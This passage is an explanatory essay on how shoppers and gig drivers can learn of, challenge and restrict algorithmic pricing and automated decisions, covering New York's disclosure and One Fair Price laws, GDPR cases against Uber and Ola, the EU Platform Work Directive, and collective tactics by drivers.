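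Disclosing the weights can also reduce trust. One volunteer trusted 412 Food Rescue less after seeing that its staff gave little weight to the factors she cared about most, such as poverty and access to food.

Well-documented cases of profit-seeking firms letting affected people choose their algorithms' weights are hard to find. The closest common practice is at AI companies, which pay people to compare a language model's answers and train the model on the pooled results. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, this has the same effect on welfare as answering each question the way a randomly chosen rater would. The company decides whose values count when it chooses whom to recruit, even if it doesn't think of the process as a vote.

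Driver-owned cooperatives give workers control through ownership instead. The Drivers Cooperative, which launched a ride-hailing app in New York in 2021, was designed to give each driver who joined a share and one vote. There is little sign that it has used pairwise comparisons to set its rules. Its members can vote out the people who decide their pay, which no survey would allow Uber's drivers to do. Riders, however, do not get a vote.

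## How users and workers can contest a system

Most people affected by pricing and allocation software, including the riders of a driver-owned cooperative, have no vote on its rules and have to challenge it from outside. Their success depends on the system's contestability, which is their practical ability to learn of a decision, obtain reasons for it, have it reviewed and get it changed.

A driver locked out of her account by a ride-hailing app could respond in several ways. At a minimum, she could ask whether software made the decision. She could also ask for the reasons, or for a person to review it. She might refuse to let software make such decisions about her, or try to stop the company from treating any driver this way. The European Union gives workers fairly strong rights to reasons and review. American shoppers have mostly gained notices and bans, and only in a few states and cities.

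### Knowing that an algorithm set the price

Shoppers often can't tell that there is anything to contest. The retail analyst Neil Saunders, interviewed in Marketplace's *Why bans on surveillance pricing are gaining traction* (2026), points out that online shoppers see only the prices in their own browsers. They can sometimes see other prices by posing as someone else, though few people would go to that trouble for a small purchase. Smalley (2026), in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*, mentions a reporter in San Francisco who found lower prices for the same New York hotel rooms after changing a web browser's location to Phoenix or the Midwest.

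New York State's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act took effect on November 10, 2025. A business that uses an algorithm and a customer's personal data to set her price must display, in capitals, "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." Each violation can cost the business up to $1,000, according to *New York Legislature Passes Ban on Personalized Pricing* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The EU has had a similar rule for online sales since 2022.

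The notice has an obvious weakness, which is that it doesn't tell a shopper whether her price went up or down. Suppose a shop normally sells a blender for $50. Its software offers Ana the blender for $42 because she has twice left one in her basket, and offers it to Ben for $58 because he never compares prices. Both see the same notice, so Ana may pass up the discount and Ben may assume his higher price is a bargain. If the shop also had to show the average price other customers paid that week, Ben would know to look elsewhere.

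The notice still has some value because it gives a suspicious shopper a reason to check another store and may embarrass some companies into dropping the practice. Loeb & Loeb's *One Fair Price Act* (2026), another law firm's briefing, suggests that businesses may also need internal controls and records of what goes into their prices, so that they know when the law requires a notice. An investigator could later ask for those records.

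### The free-speech challenge

The National Retail Federation, a trade association, sued to block the law in July 2025. The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to silence people or make them say things. But when the government makes a business state plain facts about what it sells, it needs to show little more than that the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate aim, such as informing customers.

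In its complaint, the National Retail Federation (2025) called the notice a "misleading and controverted government-scripted opinion" rather than a plain fact. It also argued that the law exempted large parts of the consumer economy for no good reason and rested on a speculative fear of discrimination and gouging, which it said other laws already prohibit. The objection to the notice has some merit, because a shop that takes $8 off Ana's blender has to attach a sentence that many people will read as a warning.

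A federal judge dismissed the case on October 8, 2025. He reasoned that the notice is "necessarily accurate" because a business has to display it only when it has used personal data to set the price (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, 2025). The retailers appealed to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that supports the retailers, lists the appeal as pending (*National Retail Federation v. James*, 2025). The state replied that the notice helps people make better-informed purchases, according to MediaPost's *New York AG Urges Court To Uphold Algorithmic Pricing Law*.

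The same appeals court has since struck down a different disclosure law. In August 2026, three judges unanimously rejected a New York City law that made DoorDash, Grubhub and Uber Eats give restaurants their customers' names, addresses and phone numbers. According to Reuters' *NYC law on sharing food delivery apps’ data unconstitutional, US appeals court* (2026), the judges objected that the law made the apps disclose information about their customers, not just about their own services. The pricing notice looks safer by that standard, since it describes how the seller set its own price.

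### Getting reasons

A driver in the EU who knows that software cut her pay can use the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, to ask why. Article 15 entitles people to a copy of their data and, for some automated decisions, to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions that a company makes solely by automated means and that affect a person legally or in a similarly significant way. Companies may make such decisions only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed. Even then, the person can usually give their side, contest the outcome and demand that a human intervene.

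Both conditions leave room for argument. A company can reply that an employee looked at the decision, so it wasn't solely automated, or that the effect was too small to matter. An 80-cent difference on a box of eggs probably fails the second condition. Under European regulators' 2018 guidance, a personalised price could qualify if it were high enough to effectively bar someone from buying. That would protect the man who lives near only one pharmacy better than it would protect the average grocery shopper.

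Drivers tested these limits in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters. Several of them, supported by Worker Info Exchange and a British drivers' union, sued Uber and a smaller rival, Ola. A lower court ruled in 2021 that Uber's matching of drivers with riders didn't significantly affect drivers. On April 4, 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely reversed this. It found that automated decisions about trips and prices do significantly affect drivers, and ordered Uber to explain how it used their data in both. Ola had to explain the "fraud probability scores" and earnings profiles it kept on drivers. Both companies had argued that disclosure would reveal trade secrets or help people cheat, but the court found that this didn't justify withholding an explanation.

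The drivers won the right to an explanation, but not money or a different formula. The case was also slow, and by the time of the ruling Uber had already begun replacing its pay formula in London. Any explanation a driver gets may therefore describe a system the company no longer uses.

In February 2025, the EU's highest court ruled on what a credit-rating firm must tell someone about an automated assessment. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-rating firm, had automatically assessed the customer as a poor risk. The court held that the customer was entitled to learn the procedure and principles the firm had actually applied, in a form an ordinary person could understand. Explaining how different data about the person would have changed the result may be enough, but handing over a complicated formula is not. If the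 firm claims that the details are a trade secret, it must show them to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

A useful explanation of a pay offer might read: "We offered you £12 for this trip. If you had accepted 90 percent of last week's offers instead of 60 percent, we would have offered £13.50." This helps a driver more than a page of coefficients would, because she can check whether the 60 percent is right, accept more trips or tell a reporter. But the explanation gives her no way to dispute whether past acceptances should affect pay at all.

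### Having a person review the decision

In August 2026, the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for letting software decide which drivers to lock out. *Automated decisions* (2026), published by the French data regulator CNIL, traces the case to a 2020 complaint by a human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, on behalf of French drivers. CNIL passed the complaint to the Dutch authority because of Uber's Amsterdam headquarters.

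The 171 complaints about Uber concerned events between 2018 and 2022. According to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary on the website of the EU's board of data regulators (EDPB), the app automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and drivers whose ratings stayed low lost their accounts permanently. The Dutch regulator found that Uber had broken the rule against fully automated decisions and hadn't told drivers enough about them. "Drivers were deactivated without warning," its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said in Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026).

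Uber told Reuters that it strongly disagreed with the decision and the "disproportionate fine", and that its policies include human review (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. The regulator accepts that the violations have stopped. Much of the appeal may depend on how much human involvement there really was in Uber's decisions in those years. In one of the 2023 cases, the Amsterdam appeal judges concluded that human involvement in dismissing drivers for alleged fraud hadn't been shown to be "much more than a purely symbolic act".

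This is the second-largest fine under the GDPR so far, behind one of €1.2 billion against Meta. It works out at about €4.8 million for each driver who complained, but fines go to the state, so a driver who lost a month's income would have to claim compensation separately. The fine also came six years after the complaint. It is therefore much better at deterring other companies than at helping drivers who were locked out.

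The EU's Platform Work Directive tries to fix some of these problems. Member states had until December 2, 2026 to write it into national law, and drivers' practical rights will depend on how each country has done so. The directive covers software that makes or merely supports decisions about platform workers, including decisions about their pay, so a company can't escape by having an employee click "approve". It protects self-employed workers too. Four of its rules matter most here:

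- The platform must tell workers which main factors its software considers and how much each one counts.
- A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account.
- A worker can ask for an explanation of a decision and then for a review, and the platform must reply to the review request in writing within two weeks.
- If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if it can't, pay compensation.

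Two weeks is a great improvement on six years, but drivers in London won't benefit because Britain has left the EU. Britain kept the GDPR's main rules but in 2025 relaxed the one on automated decisions. British companies can now make most such decisions by software alone if people can find out about them and get a human to review them.

The value of a review depends on the reviewer. Someone with 240 cases in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each, and may do little more than check that the driver's rating is below the minimum. The doctors who reviewed scores in the hospital study had far more training than such a reviewer and still corrected few of the errors. Even a careful reviewer applies the company's standard. If the minimum is 4.6 stars and a driver has 4.5 because passengers dislike her accent, a reviewer who checks only the number will uphold the decision.

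### Refusing, alone or together

The exception for contracts in Article 22 of the GDPR weakens the right to refuse automated decisions. A ride-hailing company can argue that it has to match riders and drivers by software, because no team of dispatchers could handle thousands of requests a minute. If a court accepts this, a driver can ask for a human to review her trip assignments but can't insist that a human make them.

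People can also resist a system informally. A driver can turn down a poor offer, and a shopper can log out or check prices on a friend's phone. These tactics take time and can backfire. Ana would have paid $50 for her blender instead of $42 if she had hidden her browsing history.

Refusal is more powerful when people do it together. In 2019, drivers at Reagan National Airport, outside Washington, told a local television station that they switched off their apps at the same time, just before flights landed. The software detected a shortage of drivers and raised fares, and the drivers logged back in. Some couriers for DoorDash, a food delivery company, ran a campaign to decline every order that paid less than $7, hoping the software would start offering more.

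Suppose 40 drivers are waiting at an airport where the usual fare is £20 and they keep 75 percent. If they all log off and the fare rises to £30, each earns £22.50 for a trip instead of £15. Any driver who stays online can take a passenger straight away, so the plan works only if the drivers trust one another. It also depends on pay rising with the fare. Where a company sets the two separately, as Uber now does in the UK, it could charge riders £30, still offer drivers £15, and keep the extra £10.

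Staging a shortage is harder to defend than a strike that mainly costs the employer, because passengers haven't agreed to it. A cleaner arriving on a late flight pays the extra £10 whether the shortage is real or staged. The tactic can also be legally risky, because competition law may treat self-employed drivers who agree on prices as a cartel. Formal bargaining avoids that problem where the law allows it. Massachusetts voters gave ride-hailing drivers the right to unionise in 2024, and California passed a similar law the next year. The EU directive also requires platforms to give workers a private way to contact one another, which is useful when they don't share a workplace.

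### Claims and audits on behalf of a group

A driver is unlikely to sue over £3 missing from one trip, but a lawsuit can be worthwhile if £3 is missing from each of a million trips. Since 2020, Dutch law has let non-profit organisations claim damages for a group of people. In November 2025, Worker Info Exchange warned Uber of such a claim over dynamic pay, alleging that the pay system broke European data protection law and demanding that Uber stop using it. Campaigners filed a collective claim against Uber over dynamic pay in Amsterdam in September 2026, using the Dutch law.

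This claim goes much further than the 2023 cases, which were about information. The court must first accept that the organisation is fit to represent the drivers, and people who live outside the Netherlands normally have to opt in. The drivers' side must also establish what drivers would have earned under the old formula, which the Oxford researchers couldn't do. Uber will presumably challenge any estimate of damages, as it challenged the audit's figures.

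Outside audits supply evidence that no single person could gather, and they can work without a court. Instacart ended its price tests 13 days after volunteers published their screenshots, while the French drivers waited six years for a fine. It helped the volunteers that the difference between $3.99 and $4.79 is easy to understand, that politicians were already interested, and that shoppers could easily buy their groceries elsewhere. Drivers' complaints are harder to explain, and drivers have fewer alternatives.

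Unlike volunteers, regulators can order a company to answer questions. Smalley reports that in October 2026 the FTC ordered nine companies to provide information about lower pay for particular workers as well as higher prices for particular customers. The answers go to the agency, though, and a shopper or driver can use them only if the agency publishes or acts on them.

### Stopping the practice

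Public authorities can sometimes stop a pricing practice under ordinary consumer law. In 2022, Target paid $5 million to settle a lawsuit by several California district attorneys, who alleged that its app showed people different prices in the store and in the car park. But a store may be able to personalise its prices legally if it doesn't lie about them, so several states and cities have decided to ban personalised pricing.

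Maryland passed the first of these laws, which covers food retailers and third-party delivery services. Wilson Sonsini calls it a ban on dynamic pricing, but Smalley groups it with the bans on using personal data, so a grocer would need to read the law's definition. Connecticut passed a similar ban and also requires notices about personalised prices. New Jersey followed with a grocery law in July 2026. Its ban covers data collected online and, in stores, through sensors, cameras and biometric monitoring, according to MediaPost's *New Jersey Bans 'Surveillance Pricing' For Groceries* (2026).

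New York State's legislature passed the One Fair Price Act, the broadest of the state bans, in June 2026. Seattle enacted a ban in October, and New York's city council approved a similar one on November 12 by 44 votes to 5.

| Measure | What it covers | Main exemptions or limits | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland's grocery law | Food retailers and third-party delivery services | Other sellers | Enacted |
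| New York City's bill | Prices based on personal data, online and in stores | Genuine and transparent discounts, including loyalty programmes and reductions for students or veterans | Awaiting the mayor's signature on November 17, 2026 |
| New York State's One Fair Price Act | Prices based on data that can be traced to a person or device | Loyalty programmes, coupons, subscription discounts, offers to groups such as teachers, and ride fares based only on distance and time | Unsigned in mid-November 2026 |

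Neither New York measure had been signed when those reports appeared. Mayor Zohran Mamdani welcomed the city's bill, which under the city charter becomes law after 30 days if he neither signs nor vetoes it. Governor Kathy Hochul has until December 31 to act on the state's bill and may also ask for changes. Clark's *Full list* (2026) explains that governors can negotiate "chapter amendments", in which lawmakers promise to revise a bill the following year in return for a signature now. Smalley reports that supporters fear Hochul will use one to weaken the Act, while the American Economic Liberties Project's *NY’s Surveillance Pricing Bill Is a Step in the Right Direction* (2026) argues that she should use one to strengthen it.

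The state Act would replace the current notice about personal data, which could leave the appeal judges with little to decide. It would also bar companies from collecting or sharing personal data to personalise prices. Dynamic pricing would remain legal, but a company whose software automatically changes prices more than once a day would have to disclose how often they can change and what triggers the changes. According to ArentFox Schiff's *One Price Fits All*, the Act would take effect 180 days after the governor signs it.

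The exemption for ride fares may be too narrow for ride-hailing companies, because a surge fare also depends on local demand. Uber says it relies only on the details of the trip, but a pickup point can be a person's location. Lawyers could dispute whether a fare that rises for everyone on a street corner is personalised. Uber was among the companies that argued against the city's bill, according to *Julie Menin’s surveillance pricing ban passes the council* (Tissera, 2026).

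### Who can enforce a ban

Shoppers can't sue under the state Act. Legislators removed that right from an earlier version during negotiations. The attorney general can seek up to $5,000 for a first violation and $20,000 for each later one, or the profits from the violation if those are larger. The city could fine a business up to $1,000 for each transaction.

These penalties are large compared with the overcharges, but they deter a shop only if it expects to be caught. If a shop makes an extra $2 on each personalised price, a $1,000 fine removes the profit only if the city penalises more than one such sale in 500. With a $20,000 penalty, the threshold is one in 10,000. A shopper who sees only her own price can't easily report a violation, so investigators will have to inspect companies' data and software. Letting people sue would add potential enforcers, but it would also expose honest businesses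 to weak claims from people who guessed wrongly about why a price changed.

Courts can also block a ban. On September 29, 2026, a federal judge blocked part of another New York law, which prohibited landlords from setting rents on the recommendation of certain shared software. Devlin explains in *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test* that the judge treated the recommended rents as commercial speech, which a state can restrict only if the restriction is a reasonable fit for its aims. The decision is preliminary, and the judge called it close, but Devlin thinks the One Fair Price Act is among the laws most exposed to the same argument.

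The state has a decent reply, based on a 2017 Supreme Court case about credit card surcharges. The Court gave the example of a law requiring every deli to charge $10 for a sandwich, which would regulate what the deli collects and affect speech only incidentally. A rule that bars a shop from charging Ben more than Ana because of his browsing history seems closer to the sandwich law than to a ban on advice. The parts of the Act that restrict collecting and sharing data may be harder to defend this way.

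### What a ban might cost shoppers

Industry's main argument is that algorithmic pricing saves customers money. The National Retail Federation makes this argument, according to Law360's *National Retail Federation v. James* (2025). It can be right, because a single price can cost poorer customers more or lead the seller to stop serving them, as the example of the downloadable course showed. In such cases, a ban on algorithmic pricing could hurt the people it was meant to help.

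The exemptions answer much of this objection. They still allow student discounts and coupons that anyone can clip. But a shop could no longer offer Ana $8 off because its software detected that she was hesitating, unless the offer counts as a genuine discount. Legislators would have to decide which of these discounts are worth protecting, and it isn't clear that they can do so without also protecting surcharges. For example, a shop could list the blender at $58, a price hardly anyone pays, and send everyone but Ben a coupon of the right size.

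Loyalty programmes are the largest opening of this kind. Smalley cites Consumer Reports' finding that Kroger, a grocery chain, tracks its customers' purchases and behaviour and sells the data to other companies. Kroger denies using personal data to set prices. But a chain could use such data to set each member's discounts, and a regulator would then have to judge whether the discounts were genuine. The city council's condition that discounts be "legitimate and transparent" is probably the best available test. If a shop publishes who qualifies for a discount and how much it is, a customer can see whether she is getting less than her neighbour.

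Nobody yet has good evidence of how these laws affect prices, since most are only months old or not yet in force. Saunders doubts that personalised pricing is widespread among mainstream retailers. If he is right, a ban will remove few discounts and prevent few surcharges for now, and will mainly affect what companies build next. Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports, who worked on the city's bill, expects that some businesses forced to change their pricing for New York will change it everywhere. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects to personalised pricing because it is a product of companies harvesting personal data. *Yes to California's Bill to Ban Surveillance Pricing* (Schwartz, 2026) supports the bill on those grounds. People who share this objection may think a ban is worth losing some discounts.

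### The choice of objective

A ride-hailing company could comply with all of these rules, displaying every notice, explaining its formulas in plain English, employing patient human reviewers and using no personal data to set fares. If its software raised the fare for everybody one wet evening, a cleaner who could not afford it would miss her shift, while a diner who could would take the car. The cleaner could find out exactly why the fare rose, and a reviewer could confirm that the software worked as intended. She would have nothing to correct, because the company had told its software to maximise profit.

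A ban adds a constraint to a pricing or allocation system, a right to reasons reveals part of its formula, and a review corrects mistakes in applying that formula, but the company still chooses the objective. Even under a ban on using personal data, it can charge more where people have few alternatives by setting one high price for everyone in a neighbourhood.

The Platform Work Directive comes closest to letting workers contest what the software maximises. Platforms must inform and consult workers' representatives before they introduce automated systems or change them substantially. Representatives can bring in an expert, and a company with more than 250 workers in the country must pay for one. They could use the consultation to ask why the matching software ignores drivers' waiting time, or to propose that it be counted. The company has to listen and reply, but it can refuse. A union can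 bargain for a share in choosing what the software maximises, but in practice it is more likely to win a minimum rate per mile, which is another constraint on the software.

Legislators stop at constraints partly because officials can check compliance. An inspector can check whether a shop used browsing history, and a court can count how many accounts a company closed without human review. A law that told companies to give enough weight to poorer riders would be much harder to enforce, because someone would have to decide how much is enough and measure how much each ride was worth to each rider. Many people also think a business should be free to pursue its own aims within the law. A driver can therefore get a wrong acceptance rate corrected within weeks, but she needs a seat on the board, a stronger union or a different company to change what the system is designed to achieve.
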